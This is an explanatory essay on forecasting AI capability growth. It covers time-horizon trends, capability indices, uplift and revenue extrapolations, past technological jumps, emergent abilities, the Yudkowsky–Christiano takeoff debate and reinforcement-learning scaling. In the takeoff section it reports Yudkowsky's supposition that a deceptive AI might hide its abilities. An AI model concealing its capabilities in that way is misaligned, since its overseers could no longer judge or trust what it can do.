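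Extrapolation has recently underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by year-end. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too low. But the test suite had so few tasks hard enough to challenge the model that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

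METR's November suite partly fixes this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as open-ended tasks, and models are still weaker at open-ended work that calls for judgement.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Even if measured perfectly, a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent the same gain in ability at every length. METR fits its curve by assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without that assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, and inferred from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

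Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The version with this flat stretch predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures used.

This barely affects the recent trend. The improvement was concentrated in AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may track ability more accurately than it tracks time.

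The longest tasks in this dataset take about 30 hours, so a forecast that runs from hours to years has to assume how much harder longer tasks are for an AI. If a month-long task is scarcely harder than a week-long one, horizons would shoot up while ability rose at its usual pace. Horizons could also stall while ability kept rising, if long projects require skills that shorter ones don't.

The relation between human time and difficulty also varies by field. METR looked beyond software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found that human time was a poor guide to AI success in understanding videos. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not whether progress has sped up. That seems too strong for a large acceleration that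 shows up on many measures at once, but it is a good reason not to read much into a modest bend in the trend on one measure.

### The upward curve in AI 2027

AI 2027's original timelines model gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which the horizon trend bends upwards because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that about 3.2. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

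The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the choice of curve largely determined the forecast and had little evidence behind it. We can test this objection by calculating when the 80% horizon would reach one working year, or about 2,000 hours, starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes and assuming the first doubling takes four months.

| | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
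|---|---|---|
| From 25 minutes to one year | 49 months | 29 months |
| From 25 minutes to three years | 55 months | 31 months |
| From one second to one year | 91 months | 36 months |

The bend brings the date forward by 20 months. It also makes the starting point almost irrelevant. An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach year-long ones seven months after an AI that began at 25 minutes. So titotal was right that the assumption matters a great deal. But the forecast still depends on the data, because they determine the current doubling time. If the first doubling takes seven months instead of four, the forecast lengthens from 29 months to 51.

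In its defence, the team argued that people can keep a project going for years, so an AI that matched them at every length would have an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. The team also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the related argument that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% or 80% success rate becomes a harder standard, relative to human performance, as tasks get longer. It estimates that AI measured against human reliability instead would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. The human data behind that estimate are weak, because METR's participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks.

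These arguments make some bend plausible, but they don't establish when it would start or how sharp it would be. METR's data are little help with the skills argument. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that the success curve indicates how an agent's risk of failure changes during a long task only if the early part of that task resembles a short one. This assumption failed in a controlled test with two open models, although the test did not involve agents.

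Early results fell below the published curve. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader on METR's suite at the turn of the year, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. If the ratio between its two horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was just under an hour. The doubling time has since shortened, but perhaps not by enough. A doubling time of 4.4 months in August 2025 that fell by 10% with each doubling would have reached about 2.9 months by November 2026, but METR reported 3.6. This comparison is rough because METR's figure may average over earlier months when growth was slower.

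Lifland never fully trusted the original model's output. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030, and in August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to right. By then the AI Futures Project accepted that disagreement about how the trend bends could lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC).

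In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon needed for an AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With four-month doublings, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. In the same update, he cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the median date for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

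### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking many benchmarks together. Epoch AI assigns each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope s, and finds the values that best reproduce all the known results:

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

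A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. But the result is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note. An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, unlike a time horizon, which is measured in hours.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the ECI had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points, so a steady rise in the score is consistent with exponential growth in that computation. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, which puts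 the model above the trend, but the jump is small by itself.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to rely more on coding uplift. The main advantage of this measure is that the level expected of an AC is clearer. Nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, but an AI that can replace all of a company's engineers should speed up coding by a large factor, and forecasters have some basis for debating how large.

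The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The 1 comes off because an AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1x, so only the excess measures its contribution. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an AC. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

- log₂(19) is about 4.25, so reaching 20x takes 4.25 doublings.
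- At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives an AC around May 2028.

Anthropic's surveys suggested faster growth. The uplift its engineers reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to roughly 3.6 months to allow for Mythos Preview's above-trend ECI score. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an AC arrives after about 15 months, in late 2027.

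The starting value is even less certain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the low end of a METR study's range, as something like a lower bound. METR, however, thought the study understated the speedup from AI because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The self-reported 4x is probably too high.

| Uplift in August 2026 | AC if the excess doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.6 months |
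|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 months | 32 months |
| 2x | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | 13 months | 10 months |

So inputs that the forecasters themselves discuss give dates for an AC from mid-2027 to spring 2030. The date depends much less on the multiple at which an AC is assumed to arrive. The full AI Futures Model puts an AC at 32x in the median case, and using that instead of 20x adds only three or four months to the central forecast.

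Kokotajlo defends the surveys by arguing that a steady exaggeration would not change the growth rate. If engineers always report twice the true excess over 1x, the reported excess still doubles at the same pace. But when uplift is close to 1x, a small error can greatly change the estimated growth. Had the true value at the first survey been 1.45x instead of 1.25x, the excess would have grown less than sevenfold instead of twelvefold. Engineers may also have become more prone to exaggerate as AI tools grew more impressive, which would make growth look faster than it was.

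By November the forecasters had applied the same idea to labour uplift across AI research. Lifland and colleagues found that an exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in mid-2028. Because each ECI point seems to add more uplift than the last, they also tried a more aggressive extrapolation, which extends the rate at which this return per point is rising. It gives a SAR in December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. Assuming that AI was less useful in the past brings the forecast forward because it implies a steeper rise since then. Estimating a change in the growth rate takes much better data than estimating the growth rate itself, and here the data are mostly opinions gathered over about a year.

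### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is useful for forecasting because it reflects what customers pay for AI's capabilities. The AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve linking the ECI to the leading AI developer's annualised revenue. That revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The project then guesses the annualised revenue of a company that has just built an AC, and finds the corresponding ECI score and date.

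That guess is the weak part of the extrapolation. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, the group's median range for the current rate, a tenfold error in the target moves the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of for research. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected that growth to slow soon. If a company built an AC and kept it for its own research, sales would also lag behind capability.

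Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for an AC, and took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weak support because one person chose the inputs for all three, many of them by judgement, and all three use the same model of how fast effective compute grows. Kokotajlo did not calculate the results before choosing his inputs, but Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's output before setting the uplift inputs, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

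### Trends and breaks in trend

None of these forecasts depends on a sudden jump. With a constant five-month doubling time, uplift reaches 20x in 2028 through exponential growth alone. Extrapolation can therefore support an early date for an AC without giving any reason to expect a sudden jump in capability along the way.

A trend can also break without anyone noticing for some time. If the doubling time of the horizon fell from four months to three, horizons would grow 16-fold in a year instead of eightfold. That twofold difference would be hard to detect, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of 12. Combining several models would narrow the uncertainty, but a modest acceleration could still take a year or more to confirm. A much sharper acceleration would be obvious. If the doubling time fell to one month, horizons would grow 16-fold in four months instead of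 twofold.

When a trend does break, it may be unclear whether capability jumped once, began growing faster, or both. METR's November report on Anthropic included a chart of the company's models on a version of the ECI, with recent progress at 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. This is consistent with METR's argument against a jump alone, since the slope also changed. But if part of the rise was a one-time jump, extending the 29-point rate into 2027 counts that jump again every year.

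Forecasters can also predict breaks that don't happen. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours, and progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, despite much more reinforcement learning and several very large training runs.

The data in all these charts also come from years when people still directed AI research, so they cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating once AI took over that work.

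## Past jumps in technology and in AI

Extrapolation works only while a trend holds, so it helps to know how often technologies have suddenly departed from their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, to establish a baseline for AI. Kokotajlo was one of the main authors.

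### Jumps measured in years

The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it brought a new record. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A device that now reaches 800 has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so it has arrived 95 years early. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

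Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve contained a large, robust jump, and just ten events produced all of those. Six of the ten were:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
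| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve out of 38 is 32%, but that overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain one, starting from about ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019). They therefore treat 32% as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The figure also counts a jump at any point in the period studied, which for some trends ran to centuries. In any one year, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump. Grace (2020) calculated in *Discontinuous progress in history* that such jumps, though rare, supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

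The bigger problem for a forecast about 2027 is that the study counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, a model would have to beat the record by 140 points to qualify. A model that delivered two years of progress at once would upset most AI forecasts, but the study would not have recorded it, so the 0.1% figure doesn't show how often jumps of that size occur.

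Neither of the study's two AI trends contained a ten-year jump. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years.

Progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation. If it holds, even a smaller jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

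### How steady progress produces a jump

Aeroplanes got faster year by year from 1903, but at first none could fly the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. Ships therefore held the record for the fastest crossing until 1919, when an aeroplane with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. That single crossing added to the record all the speed aeroplanes had gained since they overtook ships.

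The missile followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first missile to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace argues that anyone who had seen rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted the jump.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve reaches infinite size in the late 1860s. In fact, the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A superexponential curve for AI time horizons could fit past data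 equally well and predict the future just as badly.

Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in broader measures. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and all other trends averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the energy an explosive could release per kilogram but did not clearly make explosions cheaper. This suggests that sudden jumps in AI are more likely on a narrow task than on an index that combines many tasks.

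### Emergent abilities

In 2022, language models' abilities seemed to jump often as the models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did far better. It calls such abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, testing small models gives little warning of what larger ones will do.

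Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the scoring. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that smoother measures of the same models, such as the probability they gave to each correct word fragment, improved steadily. A task with 20 steps, each of which must go right, shows how this happens:

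| Success at each step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 of 20 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 of 20 | 82% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases its score by a tenth on a test that gives credit for each step. On 20-step tasks, the same improvement increases its score nearly sevenfold if the test counts only finished tasks.

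Scoring does not explain every sudden rise. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three text-generation tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the sudden rise remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, or error at predicting text, instead of by their size. Performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even on continuous measures.

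Du and colleagues also showed how a smooth measure can mislead. Schaeffer's team used the Brier score, which measures how close a model's probabilities are to the correct answers. On four-option questions, a model that always gives each option 25% gets a better Brier score than one that is always certain of the first option, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A model could therefore improve steadily on this measure before it had any of the ability being tested.

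Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) covers Lu and colleagues' further explanation that the supposedly new abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and learning a task from examples in the prompt. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail test but gradually on a finer one. Both tests are useful for forecasting. The pass-or-fail test measures whether the whole job gets done, which is what an employer cares about, and the finer test can show that a model is getting close. But researchers have often found the right finer test only after the ability had appeared.

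### The faster trend since 2024

The clearest break in recent AI progress was an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizons also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year since then, according to a later Epoch AI analysis.

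This was an acceleration, since no single model had to leap far ahead to produce it. At 7 extra points a year, the faster pace had added about 18 points by November 2026, more than two years of progress at the old rate.

The size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. ECI scores from before 2023 are unreliable, and the estimated turning point comes five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed. Epoch AI also cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check, because most of the benchmarks that cover a long enough period test programming and mathematics. Few people seem to have predicted the speedup. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it began while many were saying that progress from pretraining had stalled.

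### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the ECI, the new model represented about six months of progress in those two months. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's version, but a reader of Todd's post pointed out that these estimates were Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale, so they were not an independent measurement.

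Todd considered four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. Second, Anthropic might have increased training computation by an unusual amount, which would bring gains sooner but couldn't be repeated indefinitely. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger. Third, AI might have started to learn general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should last. Fourth, AI might already have been making Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

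Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Greenblatt estimated that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That is far short of the threefold pace Mythos seemed to show. Anthropic also credited the gains to human research.

Mythos alone was not enough to show whether the pace of progress had changed permanently. Anthropic's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.9x to 4.3x, depending on which earlier model it treated as the turning point, and Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend. By November, with more evidence available, dprkay's reanalysis found that a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope fitted Anthropic's models well, which matches the pattern Grace saw in older technologies. Mythos therefore looks like a real but modest jump, worth about four months of progress,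 near the start of a faster trend. Even Cotra's forecast of rapid progress in 2026 had already looked too low before Mythos appeared.

### From olympiad medals to open problems

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's best school-age mathematicians get nine hours to solve six problems. In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold.

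Medals are awarded by score cutoffs, so a small improvement can turn a silver into a gold. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI warned that the significance of a gold could vary greatly depending on whether that year's problems happened to suit AI. Afterwards, it interpreted the result of Google's model, Deep Think, as realising potential that earlier models already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest, solved one of the harder problems when given four attempts and came close on two others.

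The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain as a small improvement that crossed a threshold. AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes another, finding the exponent that determines how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known value only from 2.3755 to 2.3713. OpenAI's AI-generated proof then settled it at exactly 2.25.

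That drop was a jump in mathematical knowledge. By AI Impacts' method, it equals about 1,000 years of progress at the pace since 1990. At the average pace since 1969, when the figure was 2.81, it equals about 15 years.

AI could have solved problems that had resisted people for decades, close together, without a jump in its general capability. That capability may have risen quickly but steadily until AI passed the best human mathematicians at finding certain proofs, much as with the aeroplane's crossing of the Atlantic. The ECI supports this reading, because even Claude Fable 5.2's record in November was only a small jump. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

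The leap did not extend to every kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Most forecasts, including those from forecasting tournaments, predicted that AI would succeed in mathematics later than it did. The best-known example is a bet that came out of a longer argument about sudden change.

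### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated how fast the transition to advanced AI would be. Christiano expected it to be gradual and proposed a test based on world output, which now takes about 25 years to double. He predicted that output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He gave a faster transition about a one-in-three chance.

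Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out the main arguments. Christiano argued that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier, and that this version is already valuable. He therefore expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and to visibly speed up the economy.

Yudkowsky answered that progress often looks smooth only once people know what to measure. Scott Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation could keep weaker AI out of the economy and that a deceptive AI might hide its abilities, so economic output could stay flat until very late.

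They disagreed most over whether capability itself would jump. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains have only about four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do science and chimpanzees can't. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful and should find such easy gains early. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the curve, but saw no reason to be confident that it would make progress gradual.

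Christiano's reply is persuasive for skills that companies can measure and train, but weaker for skills they can't easily train, where unused potential could build up until somebody finds the right method.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction that they disagreed on and that would resolve soon. They settled on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at an International Math Olympiad (IMO) between 2022 and 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. After the 2025 contest, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved to "yes" in December.

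Christiano had written in advance that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would also earn "1 bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano later agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less, since neither had thought about the question for long. He had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and planned a smaller update if it won gold without doing so. Both winning models in 2025 solved five problems and failed on the sixth.

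Christiano's post also listed limits to what the bet could show. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem proving also had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky gave AI only modest odds of winning gold, so the result shows that he was less wrong than Christiano about mathematics, but it shows much less about whether takeoff will be sudden.

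Supporters of Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree about which of them has the better forecasting record. Christiano's supporters point to the huge revenue and investment that AI attracted well before it could replace people, and to its steady improvement at coding. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that he never made strong predictions about this period, because he expected the sudden change only once AI could do AI research. Christiano has reportedly lowered his estimate of the chance of a gradual takeoff to about 40%.

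His economic test remains unresolved, but an early transition would probably prove him wrong. For output to double in four years, it must grow by an average of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. If AI made the world economy double within one year before 2030, there would hardly have been time for a four-year doubling to come first.

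## Whether gains from reinforcement learning will continue

Any forecast that extends the faster trend since 2024 into 2027 depends partly on reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI found that reasoning models started well above other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The higher starting point is a one-time gain. The faster improvement might also be temporary, if it came from companies raising their RL spending from almost nothing.

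### How the training works

Developers start with a model that has finished pretraining, a large set of problems, and a program that can check the answers. The training then repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at a problem, say 16. In each one it writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer.
2. The checking program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
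3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment to keep the training stable.

If checking a result or abandoning a dead end leads to more right answers, the model learns to do it more often, so nobody has to show it how to reason. But when all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

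Agents learn in much the same way, except that an attempt is a series of actions, such as opening files, changing code and running it. The score may come only at the end, after hours of work. Forecasts of a transition near 2027 rely on this kind of training because an Automated Coder (AC) mostly needs skills whose results a computer can check.

### How much RL has contributed

Pretraining loss is one way to separate RL's contribution from pretraining's. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any RL. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

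*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The figures below come from the summary in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
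| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than any of them but scored below both reasoning models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Some of the gap also comes from o3 reasoning for longer each time someone uses it.

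Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since early 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. RL is therefore no longer the only source of progress at the frontier, and a slowdown in RL would not necessarily stop that progress.

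The revival of pretraining might be a one-off too. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, suspects that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text, which Cotra and Denain say came entirely from the company's own code.

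### Do the gains level off?

The largest public experiment on RL scaling is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for an hour. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems to test it. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to its average pass rate R:

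R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the highest pass rate the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to get half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In a made-up example, R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model then passes 40% of the tests after 10,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 20,000, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 80,000. Each doubling takes twice as much additional computation as the one before and raises the pass rate by less.

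Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. They also found that training recipes have different performance ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, including the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a company that tests its ideas only in short runs may pick the wrong recipe.

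These ceilings apply to one model practising on one set of problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a much larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the RL computation. A company whose training has levelled off can therefore start again from a better pretrained model, change the recipe or write harder problems. The experiment doesn't show that gains would also level off over a series of RL courses.

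*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of computation brings the same improvement. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, because the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' computing budgets. Predictions for up to twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

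Forecasters must extrapolate far beyond one doubling of computation to reach 2027, and the two laws give different predictions over that range. In the example above, the S-curve can add at most eight points after 40,000 GPU-hours, however much more computation is used. A law that adds five points per doubling would add 30 after six doublings. Forecasters cannot yet tell from public experiments which law applies to a frontier company.

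### New abilities or more reliable ones?

RL can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. This raises the possibility that it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding any new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a pretrained model solves each one 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average score from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, but the RL-trained model still solves only one.

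*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared pretrained models with RL-trained versions of them on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Across several model families and RL methods, the RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the pretrained models solved more when allowed many. The pretrained models could already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used. Distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

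If this held in general, pretraining would limit how far RL could go. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a related view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing other training methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

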